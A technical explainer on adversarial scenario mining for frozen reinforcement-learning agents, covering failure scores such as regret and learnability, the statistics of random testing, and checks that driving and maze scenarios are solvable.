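# Adversarial scenario mining: searching for the situations in which a trained agent fails

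## What it means to test a fixed policy, and why random testing misses failures

Adversarial scenario mining tests trained agents, such as the software that drives a simulated car or keeps a simulated robot upright. The tester leaves the agent unchanged and searches for situations in which it fails. The search can use an optimiser, a second learned agent or a generative model. Engineers use the method on agents that do well on average but whose rare failures would be expensive or dangerous.

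Research on adversarial scenario mining comes from several fields, which use different names for it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) treats it as a branch of safety validation for machines in which software and physical parts interact over time. Software engineers speak of search-based testing, and *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni et al., 2026) presents a general tool that supports this technique among others. In machine learning, it grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2019) applied this idea to games, where an opponent's movements take the place of the altered input. Depending on the paper, a scenario may be called a configuration, an initial condition, a level or a disturbance trajectory.

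### A car at a crossing

A simulated car is approaching a pedestrian crossing. Ten times a second, its control software receives an observation (the car's speed, the distance to the crossing, and the positions of any people the sensors detect) and outputs an action, which sets the steering, throttle and brake. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its parameters by trial and error to increase *reward*, a number the designers assign to each step. Here the reward might be a small positive amount for each metre of progress and a large negative amount for hitting someone.

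The *simulator* computes what happens next. Gross and colleagues ask only two operations of it: "reset", which sets up the start of a run, and "step", which takes an action and gives back the next observation and reward. A *scenario* is one complete test situation. It might specify a wet road, a starting speed of 50 km/h, a van parked just short of the crossing and a pedestrian who walks out from behind the van after 1.8 seconds. One run of the policy through one scenario is a *rollout*, and the *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, write the expected return of a driving policy with parameters θ in a scenario ξ as

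J(θ; ξ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, uₜ) ],

where sₜ is the state at step t, uₜ the control command, r the reward and γ the discount on later rewards.

The formula uses an expectation because two rollouts of the same scenario can end differently. Sensor noise may vary, and some policies choose their actions partly at random. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) write X for the conditions the tester can set and Z for the randomness the tester can neither set nor observe. They let c(X, Z) equal 1 when the rollout ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Each scenario then has its own chance of failure, and the policy's *failure probability*, p = E[c(X, Z)], is the average of these chances over scenarios drawn from the distribution expected in use.

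Average return is a poor guide to p. Suppose the reward is 1 for a clean crossing and −100 for a collision. A policy that never collides averages 1.00, and one that collides once in 10,000 crossings averages 0.99, a difference that most people comparing two training runs would ignore.

### The target becomes part of the environment

During training, the policy changes after every batch of rollouts. The tester works on a finished copy with fixed parameters, called the *target policy*. This matches ordinary practice for safety-critical systems. Gleave and colleagues point out that engineers validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults.

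Failures logged during training don't reliably show where the finished policy fails. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang et al., 2026) reran 4,547 parking scenarios from a training log with the final agent. Of the recorded failures, 71 (about 60%) became passes, while 20 passes became failures, and the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. For a car that steers from camera images, 518 of 5,162 outcomes changed and the failure rate rose from 11.5% to 12.8%. Exploration noise during training may explain some of these reversals, but the log still records the behavior of a different policy from the one being tested.

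Freezing the policy also simplifies the mathematics. Put a second decision-maker in the crossing example, an *adversary* that controls the pedestrian and tries to bring about a collision. If car and pedestrian both learn, this is a two-player game, and the best behaviour for either depends on what the other is currently doing. Once the car stops learning, its response to any given situation is a fixed probability distribution. The adversary can treat that response as one more fact about the world, like the friction of the road. With a for the pedestrian's move, b for the car's action, π for the target policy and T for the rules of the original game, the chance of passing from state s to state s′ becomes

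P(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b).

The car's action no longer appears on the left-hand side. This makes the problem a Markov decision process, in which one decision-maker picks actions and the next state depends only on the current state and the action picked. Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms apply to it directly. Gleave and colleagues used one to train adversaries against simulated wrestling and football robots. The adversaries beat most of the robots after training for 20 million timesteps each, less than 3% of the experience used to train their opponents.

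The problem is simpler still if the adversary chooses every disturbance before the rollout starts. The parked van, the wet road and the moment the pedestrian steps out form a list of numbers, which the simulator and the frozen policy convert into an outcome. The search is then an ordinary optimisation over that list. Corso and colleagues frame the whole field this way, holding the system and environment constant so that only the disturbances the tester injects can change the result.

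The reduction is more complicated when the policy has memory, because the policy may then act differently in two situations that look identical, depending on what happened earlier. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds the relevant history to the state, which keeps the reduction valid but makes the problem larger. The same paper shows that an attacker who knows both the environment and the policy exactly can compute the best attack by planning, in time polynomial in the size of the model, while an attacker without that knowledge has to learn by interacting. Driving simulators have far too many states for exact planning, so in practice testers use search or learning instead.

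The two sides in a game can also share a goal. In driving, the pedestrian and the driver both want to avoid a collision, but an adversary controlling the pedestrian can cause one that even a perfect driver couldn't avoid. Partly for this reason, Gleave and colleagues used only zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

### Access to the policy and the simulator

How a tester can search for failures depends on their access to the system. With *black-box* access, the tester can only supply inputs and observe what the policy does. Corso and colleagues also count a system as a black box when its design is known but too complicated to reason about, so a tester who has every weight of a large network may still treat it as a black box. *White-box* access means the tester has a usable description of the internals, and *grey-box* access falls between the two.

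Gradients are the most direct benefit of access to a policy's internals. They show how to change a scenario slightly to make the outcome worse, which a black-box tester has to find by trial and error. But the gradient has to run through the simulator as well as the policy, and many simulators do not supply one. Internal activations can help without any gradient. Do and colleagues examine the hidden layers of a driving network and measure, among other things, how much of the visual evidence behind a decision lies outside the lanes, vehicles and other regions that matter for driving. A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, uses these measurements to diagnose a weakness, and a language model plans new scenarios around it.

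Some of this information can be approximated from outside the agent. In *Curiosity-Driven and Victim-Aware Adversarial Policies*, Gong, Yang and colleagues knew the rewards that their target collected but nothing about its network. They trained their own network to predict the target's future reward from each state, and used its hidden layer to steer the adversary towards unfamiliar states. The adversaries' average win rate was a modest 7.3% higher than that of the strongest earlier method.

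Simulators differ in how much access they give the tester. Some let the tester read the full state of the world or restart from any chosen moment, while others only run from the beginning. An overview from the Stanford AI Lab describes a test of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which the testers could not see the simulator's state at all but still found failures by choosing its random seeds. This arrangement suits a company that wants an outside test without showing anyone its code.

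### Finding, estimating and training

Three jobs use much the same machinery, and results from one often get quoted as if they answered another.

*Falsification* is the search for any scenario in which the policy fails. One counterexample is enough, however improbable it is in real use. Uesato and colleagues point out that a searcher who knew every scenario's chance of failure would do best to pick the scenario with the highest chance and run it repeatedly until the policy failed. Corso and colleagues describe a stricter version, in which the goal is to find the most probable failing scenario.

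*Failure probability estimation* means estimating how often the policy would fail in use. Rerunning the worst scenario can't provide this estimate, which has to account for every region where failures occur, weighted by how often each comes up. A search's hit rate can also be far from the policy's failure probability. In the parking experiment, the best search by Xu and colleagues proposed 50 scenarios, of which an average of 14.5, or 29%, produced failures absent from the training log. The agent's own failure rate was about 1.4%.

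Generating *training scenarios* has a different measure of success: whether the policy improves after practising on them. A high loss does not guarantee this. In an example from Do and colleagues, two collisions have the same score, but one happens because the policy recognises another road user too late and the other because it attends to irrelevant parts of the road. Practising on one may do little to prevent the other. Training also changes the policy, and so changes the environment the adversary had been learning about.

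### The arithmetic of random testing

An alternative to searching is to draw scenarios at random from the distribution expected in use, run the policy in each, and count the failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, all n runs pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−pn) for small p.

Let the car fail at one crossing in 10,000. After 10,000 runs the expected number of failures is one, yet there is a 37% chance of having seen none. Getting that chance down to 5% takes 30,000 runs. (Uesato and colleagues put the chance of a clean record after 2/p runs, here 20,000, at more than 50%. That is a slip: their own formula gives e^(−2), or about 13.5%.)

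The same formula also gives an upper bound on p when every run passes. Setting the chance of n passes to 5% gives (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure, and statisticians call it the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or major injuries. Applied to their published series, it gave upper limits on the rate of major vascular injury ranging from 4 per 1,000 operations to 12 per 100. The approximation is close even for small samples. At n = 20 it gives 15%, compared with an exact value of 14%.

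| Runs, all passed | Chance of this record if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 333 |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1 in 3,333 |
| 30,000 | 5% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 1 in 33,333 |

Corso and colleagues also give a bound from Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, that involves the square of the failure rate. Supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 at the same 5% level requires about 184 million clean runs under this bound, instead of 30,000, because the bound does not account for the small variance of rare events.

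Even the tighter rule can require a great deal of testing. Uesato and colleagues imagine a company for which one at-fault accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of good driving. The company needs a crash rate below one per 100 million miles, and by the rule of three, showing this takes 300 million miles without a crash. Simulation is easier, but Xu and colleagues note that a single run can take tens of seconds. At 30 seconds each, 30,000 runs occupy one machine for more than ten days. Any change to the policy restarts the count, since the limit applies only to the policy that was tested. Measuring a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. A standard error of 10% of the rate requires about 100 observed failures, or about a million runs if the policy fails once in 10,000.

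Random testing is most likely to miss failures when the budget is small. At the parking agent's failure rate of 1.4%, a batch of 50 random runs has roughly an even chance of containing no failure. Xu and colleagues found an average of 0.5 new failures per 50 random runs, compared with 14.5 for their best search. The search had an advantage, because it used models trained on thousands of logged episodes and queried them many times for each scenario it proposed. The gap can be wider for rarer failures, such as those of a humanoid controller tested by Uesato and colleagues, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

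A clean record is also weak evidence about any particular kind of situation. Suppose the car passes 30,000 random approaches, only three of which include a van hiding a pedestrian. The upper limit on its failure rate is 1 in 10,000 for the whole distribution, but 63% for approaches with a van hiding a pedestrian. More random runs would lower that second figure slowly, because most of them would be empty crossings, whereas a search can target the approaches with the van.

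Before searching, the tester has to decide which scenarios the search may use, what counts as a failure and which number the search should maximise. The tester then checks that the scenarios can be solved, because otherwise the results will fill up with unavoidable failures, such as collisions with pedestrians whom no driver could have avoided. Next, the tester runs the search, using schedules that start it on easier problems and measures that stop it from returning the same failure repeatedly. The tester reruns the failures it finds, estimates how often such failures would occur in use, and only then considers retraining the policy.

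## Defining the scenario space, the failure and the score to maximise

The tester chooses the parameters that describe a scenario and the values each can take. The *scenario space* is the set of all allowed combinations, and a search can only find scenarios within it. For driving, Do and colleagues include the road layout, the traffic signals, the starting states of everyone on the road and how other road users behave during the run. Some parameters are discrete, such as whether a bus is present, and others are continuous, such as the bus's speed.

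### What the parameters can express

The smallest scenario spaces vary only the start of a run or a few fixed properties of the surroundings. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which the target drives a car on a circular two-lane road with two other cars, each moving at a constant angular speed. A scenario consists only of those two speeds. A search of this space can find speeds at which the other cars box the target in, but it cannot test whether the target reacts in time to a car that brakes suddenly, because the other cars never brake.

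*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that has to find its way through small grid mazes. A generator that places only walls and a goal cannot reveal that the agent has never learned to use a key. Mead and colleagues added a key and a locked door, but in most random mazes the agent could still walk round the door and ignore the key. The mazes that required the key were a very small part of the enlarged space. Even when the scenario space includes a failure, the search may very rarely sample the region where it occurs.

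The movements of other actors can be described coarsely or in detail. At the pedestrian crossing, four numbers might be enough: the friction of the road, the car's starting speed, the position of the van and the moment the pedestrian steps out. But if the pedestrian then walks in a straight line at a fixed speed, the space excludes pedestrians who hesitate halfway and turn back. Describing the path with five waypoints, each with two coordinates and a time, adds 15 numbers and allows for this behaviour.

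At the fine end, the adversary injects a disturbance at every step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) describes disturbances to the system's movement, its observations and the randomness inside the system under test. If the adversary nudges the pedestrian in two directions and shifts the sensor reading in two directions, ten times a second for ten seconds, a scenario has 400 numbers. This space contains far more failures than the four-number version, but it is harder to search, and in much of it the pedestrian jitters in ways no person would. Bounds on each disturbance and a probability distribution over the disturbances keep the search closer to events that could happen. A tester looking for the most likely failure also needs the distribution to compute the score.

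The length of a run also restricts the scenario space. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, varied the positions of 20 footballers and the ball and stopped each run after 128 steps, so their search could not find mistakes that take most of a match to develop. Do and colleagues similarly criticise earlier searches for driving failures, whose hand-made parameters limited what they could find. When a search finds no failures, the report should therefore list the parameters and their ranges, because the result does not cover scenarios outside them.

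### Failure as an event or as a margin

The simplest definition of failure is binary, such as whether the car hits someone. A binary signal matches what the tester cares about and is hard to misread, but it cannot guide a search until the first failure is found. Suppose the pedestrian steps out after 1.0, 1.4 and 1.8 seconds in three runs, and the car stops 6, 2.5 and 0.4 metres short. The signal is 0 each time, although the third run came close to a collision.

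A graded signal records how close. If dₜ is the gap between the car and the pedestrian at step t, the margin of a rollout τ is

m(τ) = minₜ dₜ,

and the search maximises −m(τ). The three runs now score −6, −2.5 and −0.4, which suggests trying a later step-out time next. Corso and colleagues require a graded measure to cross a fixed threshold exactly when the run breaks the specification, so that the search and the final verdict agree. Keeping the margins also lets the tester tighten the threshold later, from contact to half a metre for instance, without running the simulations again.

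When a requirement has several parts, testers can write it in *temporal logic*, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. Corso and colleagues recommend the *robustness* of such a formula as a natural basis for the score. Robustness measures how far a run is from violating the requirement. For "always" it takes the minimum over time, for "eventually" the maximum, and for "and" the smaller of the two parts' values. Suppose the car must always stay at least 0.5 metres from the pedestrian and must eventually get past the crossing. If it comes no closer than 0.8 metres and ends 2 metres past the crossing, the margins are 0.3 and 2, so the robustness is 0.3.

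Scoring scenarios by margin alone can rank them wrongly. A car creeping past a parked van with 0.3 metres to spare has a smaller gap than one that is 2 metres from a pedestrian and closing at 50 km/h, but the second car is about 0.14 seconds from a collision. Dividing the gap by the closing speed ranks the two correctly. A gentle bump and a fatal impact also both have a gap of zero, so the score can't separate them unless the tester adds the speed of impact. Do and colleagues describe a similar problem for scores in general. Few scenarios produce failures when the scenario generator is weak, and so many do when the policy is weak that the score hardly distinguishes them.

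A margin is also awkward for an adversary trained by reinforcement learning, because it is a minimum over the run, whereas standard algorithms maximise a sum of rewards. For this reason, So and colleagues replace their graded safety function with a 0/1 failure indicator. Another solution is to set the adversary's reward at each step to the amount by which the smallest gap so far has shrunk. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the starting gap minus the final margin. This solution requires the adversary's state to include the smallest gap so far. An optimiser that receives only one number at the end of each run can use the margin directly.

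### Lowest return

Write J(π, ξ) for the expected return of the target policy π in scenario ξ. The most direct adversarial score is

S_low(ξ) = −J(π, ξ),

which selects the scenarios in which the target does worst. If the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, J equals the success rate p, and the score ranks scenarios in the same order as 1 − p.

With a more elaborate reward, the episode with the lowest return may not be the worst failure. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) trained a simulated wheeled robot to reach a goal using laser range readings. The robot loses 4 points for a collision, 0.01 for each step, and another 0.1 for each step within 0.4 metres of an obstacle. At ten steps a second, a robot that idles beside a wall for ten seconds loses 11 points before discounting, nearly three times the penalty for a collision. A search for the lowest return could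 therefore find mostly idling robots when the tester is looking for collisions. Scoring the failure itself, or its margin, avoids this.

A more serious weakness is that the score doesn't depend on whether any policy could have avoided the failure. So and colleagues give the example of an adversary that combines an extreme snowstorm with a high starting speed, so that the car is certain to lose its grip. Every policy fails in this scenario, yet it gets the highest possible score. In a toy problem from the same paper, an agent falling down a map starts in an easy region 90% of the time, in an impossible one 9.99% of the time, and in a hard but solvable one 0.01% of the time, so random sampling produces 999 impossible starts for every hard one. An agent that fails in both regions gets the same return in each, so the lowest-return score cannot separate the few informative failures from the many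 impossible ones.

### Regret, and regret against a reference

Regret subtracts the target's return from the best return anyone could have obtained in the same scenario:

Regret(ξ) = J(π*, ξ) − J(π, ξ),

where π* is the best policy for ξ. If every failure earns the same return, the snowstorm has a regret of zero, because the best policy fails there too. The condition matters. If the car earns reward for every metre before the crash, a policy that crashes later has a higher return, and an impossible scenario can have positive regret.

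The definition also depends on what the best policy may know. A policy chosen for one scenario can behave as though it knew that a pedestrian was waiting behind the van, while the target has to allow for both possibilities. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Monette, Letcher and colleagues, 2025) describes regret that no training can remove for reasons of this kind. If chance or missing information keeps the target's return below 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, its regret against a perfect return of 1 stays above 0.3. For regret to indicate an avoidable mistake, π* must have the same observations and controls as the target.

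Finding π* is usually impractical. So and colleagues describe a method called FARR that trains a new policy for each scenario, which is expensive and may still fall short in the hardest cases. A cheaper estimate uses one or more existing *reference policies* π₁, …, πₙ:

R_ref(ξ) = maxᵢ J(πᵢ, ξ) − J(π, ξ).

No reference can beat the best policy, so J(πᵢ, ξ) ≤ J(π*, ξ) for every i, and R_ref(ξ) ≤ Regret(ξ). Reference-based regret is therefore a lower bound on true regret, provided the references play under the same rules as the best policy. Even a weak reference is useful, because if it succeeds where the target fails, success was possible. Samvelyan and colleagues used earlier versions of the target and simple built-in bots as references.

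The inequality holds for expected returns but may fail for averages over a few runs. Suppose two equally good football policies each score or concede with equal chance, for a return of +1 or −1. The difference between their averages over four runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a search that keeps the largest of thousands of such differences will keep many that are large only by chance. The tester has to rerun the scenarios it kept before relying on the bound.

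A low R_ref proves little, because the references may fail in the same scenarios as the target. Mead and colleagues saw this with PAIRED, a training method that estimates regret by comparing the agent with a second agent trained on the same mazes. Neither agent had learned to use the key, so they scored almost the same on mazes that required it, and the generator was not rewarded for producing those mazes. A reference built in another way, such as a planner with access to the map, is less likely to share the target's failures.

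### Learnability

*Learnability* needs no reference. It is defined from the target's success rate alone:

L(ξ) = p(1 − p).

The score is p(1 − p), where p is the target's success rate. It is zero when the target always succeeds or always fails, and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. Rutherford and colleagues, who took the measure from earlier work on training curricula, interpret p as the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p as the room left for improvement. The score is also the variance of an attempt's outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

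The formula applies only when each run either succeeds or fails. Monette and colleagues extended it to graded returns. Variance alone did not work, because in several environments the agent's returns varied widely in levels where it did very badly. So they multiplied the standard deviation of a level's returns by a bell curve centred on the average return over all levels, which lowers the score of levels whose returns are far from that average.

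### Four scenarios, three rankings

A small example shows the differences. A target and a reference each attempt four scenarios ten times, receiving a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Scenario | Target succeeds | Reference succeeds | Lowest-return score, as 1 − p | Estimated regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0/10 | 0/10 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0/10 | 10/10 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
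| C | 5/10 | 10/10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 10/10 | 10/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B get the same lowest-return score, although A may be impossible and the reference never fails in B. B has the highest regret. C has the highest learnability and the other three score zero, so B, the target's most reliable avoidable failure, scores the same as D, which the target has mastered.

That ranking makes sense for training. An agent that fails every attempt at B receives the same reward whatever it tries, and the reward gives it little indication of which actions to change. In C, it can compare its successes with its failures. So and colleagues object that, even in training, scoring every unsolved scenario as zero neglects those that are difficult but feasible.

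Learnability is also good for locating the boundary between a policy's reliable and unreliable behaviour. Suppose a tester varies when the pedestrian steps out, from a moment when the car always stops to one when it never does. The success rate falls from 1 to 0 across that range, and learnability peaks where the success rate passes 0.5. The tester can map the boundary by concentrating runs around that peak.

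In worst-case testing, however, the tester wants to find B. Learnability can also rank unavoidable failures first. If black ice sends the car off the road in half of all runs no matter who is driving, learnability is at its maximum even though regret is zero. Rutherford and colleagues restrict their method to environments with deterministic rules and binary outcomes, which rules out this kind of luck.

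The zeros in the table are also rough estimates, because they come from only ten runs. After ten straight failures in B, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is still 26%, which would put the learnability at 0.19. With more runs, a tester can check whether the target never solves B or solves it occasionally.

### Approximating regret without a reference

Much of the evidence about these scores comes from *unsupervised environment design*, a branch of reinforcement learning that generates training scenarios (called levels) automatically. Many of its methods aim for high regret but estimate it from the agent's own runs. They use the *critic*, a network trained alongside the policy to predict future return. Let V(oₜ) be the critic's prediction from the observation at step t. *Positive value loss* (PVL) is

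PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ), with δₜ = rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ),

where T is the length of the run, γ the discount, and λ a setting that controls how far ahead the estimate looks. *Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) uses the highest return the agent has ever obtained on the level, R_max:

MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ ( R_max − V(oₜ) ).

PVL and MaxMC can be compared in a simplified case where the only reward is 1 for success at the end of the run, and γ and λ are both 1. At the first step, the inner sum of PVL is then the actual return minus the critic's prediction. If the critic correctly predicts the success rate p, successes contribute 1 − p and failures contribute nothing, so the expected PVL is p(1 − p), which is learnability. MaxMC is 1 − p for any level the agent has solved at least once, which equals regret if the best policy always succeeds. Both scores are zero for a level the agent has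 never solved, such as B.

An inaccurate critic changes the ranking. Suppose it predicts 0.6 in scenario B, where the agent always fails, and 0.8 in scenario D, where the agent always succeeds. In B, PVL is zero because the return is below the prediction, and MaxMC is −0.6. In D, both scores are 0.2, so both rank D above B.

To test the two approximations, Rutherford and colleagues ran the best navigation policy trained with MaxMC on random levels and collected 2,500 of them, spread evenly over ten bins of success rate from 0 to 1. They ran the policy again on each level for 512 steps in ten parallel copies. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability and a slight positive correlation with success rate. On solvable levels, a higher success rate means lower regret, so the correlation with success rate should have been negative. PVL was weakly correlated with learnability, but it varied so much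 that levels the policy already solved often scored as high as learnable ones.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the critic causes this, because it cannot predict returns well when the robot sees only part of its surroundings. Their test covers one policy in one environment, but the effect also appears in the levels that training methods kept. *Prioritised Level Replay* (PLR) stores high-scoring random levels and trains on them again. When PLR used MaxMC as its score, the stored levels had a median success rate of 98% and a mean learnability of 0.02. Levels selected directly for learnability had a mean success rate of 59% and a mean learnability of 0.22.

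The same paper tried a score of 1 − p(success). When training used only solvable levels, where this score is close to true regret, the resulting policy matched the one trained on learnable levels, both on its worst levels and on a hand-designed test set. Without the restriction, the score performed poorly because it favoured unsolvable levels, like scenario A in the table. Both results measure the trained policy, so they are indirect evidence about searches for failures in a fixed policy. But the score gives every impossible level the maximum value in those searches too.

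Later work supports the view that the approximations are at fault, rather than regret itself. Monette and colleagues trained agents in a maze environment where true regret can be calculated. On each policy's worst solvable levels, their method with true regret clearly beat all the others, including the same method with learnability. In a harder environment where regret can't be calculated, their method improved on earlier ones only when it used learnability. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted learnability because of Rutherford and colleagues' findings. PVL and MaxMC are still common enough that *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) presents them as the scores used in PLR and related methods.

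Mead and colleagues agree that PVL and MaxMC favour levels with a high success rate, and propose replacing them with *Maximised Negative Advantage* (MNA), which is designed to find levels where the agent's return falls short of what the critic predicted during the run. Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 at the start of a maze and 0.9 once the agent holds the key beside the door, but the agent then wanders off and fails. In a deterministic maze, another policy could make the same moves to reach the door and continue from there. If the critic is right, a return of 0.9 was available (ignoring discounting), so the regret at the start is at least 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. MNA averages estimates of this kind over the run.

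The table shows the average share of hand-designed test levels that agents solved after training with each score. ACCEL is a variant of PLR that also makes small changes to high-scoring levels. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares.

| Training method and score | Mazes with a key | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 52% | 0% |
| Learnability | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 3% | 13% |
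| PLR with MaxMC | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 84% | 36% |
| ACCEL with PVL | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 90% | 21% |

MNA is far ahead in the key mazes, but in Sokoban it only ties with MaxMC under PLR and does worse than MaxMC under ACCEL. Mead and colleagues suggest that this is because most random Sokoban levels are impossible and many of the rest are hard, so using a score to select difficult levels helps less. Learnability does poorly in Sokoban, which qualifies the advice to use it for training, at least when levels come from a random generator.

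Scores designed for training do not always work for testing a fixed policy. *PACE* (2026) criticises regret estimates for inheriting the critic's errors, and instead scores a level by how much the policy's parameters change when the agent trains on it. A target policy's parameters do not change, so the tester would have to train a copy, and would find out what the copy can still learn. For MNA, Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, because an optimistic critic can give impossible levels a high score. During training, the agent may improve enough to solve such a level, and the score can then rise above zero. A fixed target that always fails in scenario B will never solve it, so the rule excludes the failure a tester most wants to find. The tester needs other evidence to distinguish B from A.

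## Checking that a generated scenario can be solved

When a target agent fails every attempt at a scenario, rerunning the agent cannot show whether the scenario is impossible. The tester needs either a policy that solves it or a proof that none can.

### Which policies count

A scenario ξ is *solvable* if at least one admissible policy would succeed in it. In symbols, with Π for the set of admissible policies,

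∃ π ∈ Π such that P(π succeeds in ξ) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the chance of failure that the tester will tolerate. In a simulator without randomness, ε can be zero.

Whether a scenario counts as solvable often depends on the choice of Π, the set of admissible policies. The tester has to state what an admissible policy can observe, how long it takes to react, and how hard it can brake and steer. The policy also needs a task to complete, because otherwise it could avoid hitting anyone by never moving the car.

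Limiting what a policy can observe does not remove every unfair advantage. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van after 1.8 seconds, a policy that always brakes hard at 1.5 seconds avoids the collision without observing anything forbidden, but only because its timing happens to suit this scenario. The tester can rule this out by requiring the same policy to succeed in a second version of the scenario, where the pedestrian stays behind the van and sudden braking counts as a mistake.

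Solvability also depends on whether the other actors react. If an attacking car replays a fixed path, finding one route around it is enough to show that the scenario can be solved. That route doesn't prove the scenario is solvable when a policy controls the attacker, because the attacker may respond to the escape, for example by swerving when the agent swerves.

### Braking and steering

Suppose a car is travelling at v = 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at a = 6.5 m/s². A stationary obstacle appears ahead. If the car takes δ seconds to react, it needs

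d = vδ + v²/(2a)

metres to stop. The braking term is 400/13, or about 31 m, and every tenth of a second of reaction time adds 2 m. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds the total is about 41 m.

| Obstacle appears at | Instant reaction | 0.5 s reaction | Longest reaction time that avoids a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Hits at 8.7 m/s | Hits at 14.3 m/s | None |
| 35 m | Stops | Hits at 8.7 m/s | 0.21 s |
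| 45 m | Stops | Stops | 0.71 s |

In the 25 m case, no driver can brake in time, however fast they react. In the 35 m case, only a driver who reacts very quickly can stop. In the 45 m case, a driver who reacts in half a second can stop, but one who takes a full second needs 51 m and hits the obstacle.

These answers change if the car can also steer. Suppose it has to move 2 m sideways to clear the obstacle, and its tyres can also supply 6.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration. The move takes √(2 × 2/6.5) ≈ 0.78 seconds, during which the car travels about 16 m. The 25 m case becomes solvable for a driver who reacts within 0.46 seconds, and the 35 m case for one who reacts within 0.96 seconds. Swerving is especially useful at high speed, because the distance it needs grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. With these figures, at speeds above about 10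 m/s, swerving takes less distance than braking.

The steering calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the sideways acceleration begins at once and that the car uses all its grip for steering. Finishing the move parallel to the lane takes 22 m instead of 16 m. The swerve also needs free space beside the obstacle, so an oncoming car can make the scenario unsolvable again.

Whether a scenario can be solved can also depend on when the test begins. A careful driver might slow down before passing a van that hides part of a crossing. At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the car stops in just under 25 m. A collision that braking cannot prevent once the pedestrian appears may therefore have been avoidable a few seconds earlier. The collision may be the target's fault if it chose to approach at 20 m/s, but not if the scenario started the car at that speed right next to the van,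 with no chance to slow down.

### Exact planners and physical bounds

A solvability test can accept an impossible scenario, which adds a worthless failure to the results, or reject a solvable one, which may hide a real fault in the target.

An exact planner makes neither mistake if it uses the same rules and definition of success as the simulator. It is practical in small, deterministic worlds such as the key mazes. Each state in a maze records the agent's position, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open, so a maze of 13 by 13 squares has at most 676 states. The planner can check them all almost instantly and either find a route or show that none exists.

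The planner may still have more information than the target. In a maze with a limit of 50 steps, a planner with the whole map might find a 30-step route, while an agent that sees only nearby squares needs 70 steps because it has to look for the key first. If the tester wants only scenarios that the agent could have solved, this test accepts some that it should reject.

Exact planning quickly becomes impractical for driving. Describing the position, heading, speed and rate of turn of two cars takes ten numbers. If each can have 50 values, there are about 10¹⁷ states, even without pedestrians or traffic lights.

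A *physical bound* replaces the full calculation with generous assumptions. The tester gives the car an instant reaction and the best possible grip, and lets it brake or steer freely. If the car still cannot avoid the collision, the scenario is unsolvable and can be rejected. A scenario that passes this test may still be unsolvable, because a real car would have less grip and react more slowly.

Stopping distance alone does not give a safe bound of this kind, because the car might be able to swerve or the pedestrian might leave the lane before it arrives. *Reachability analysis* accounts for more of these possibilities by calculating every position the car could occupy at each moment and removing those that other road users occupy. If the calculation includes every position the car could reach, and at some moment none of them is free, the collision is unavoidable. *Generating Safety-Critical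 Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier methods that use such calculations to generate difficult traffic, by editing other vehicles' movements until the tested car has little drivable space left.

### Reference drivers and optimised solutions

An expert or other reference policy, of the kind used to estimate regret, can also be used to test whether a scenario is solvable. If the policy succeeds under the target's rules, the scenario can be solved, but a failure doesn't show that it can't.

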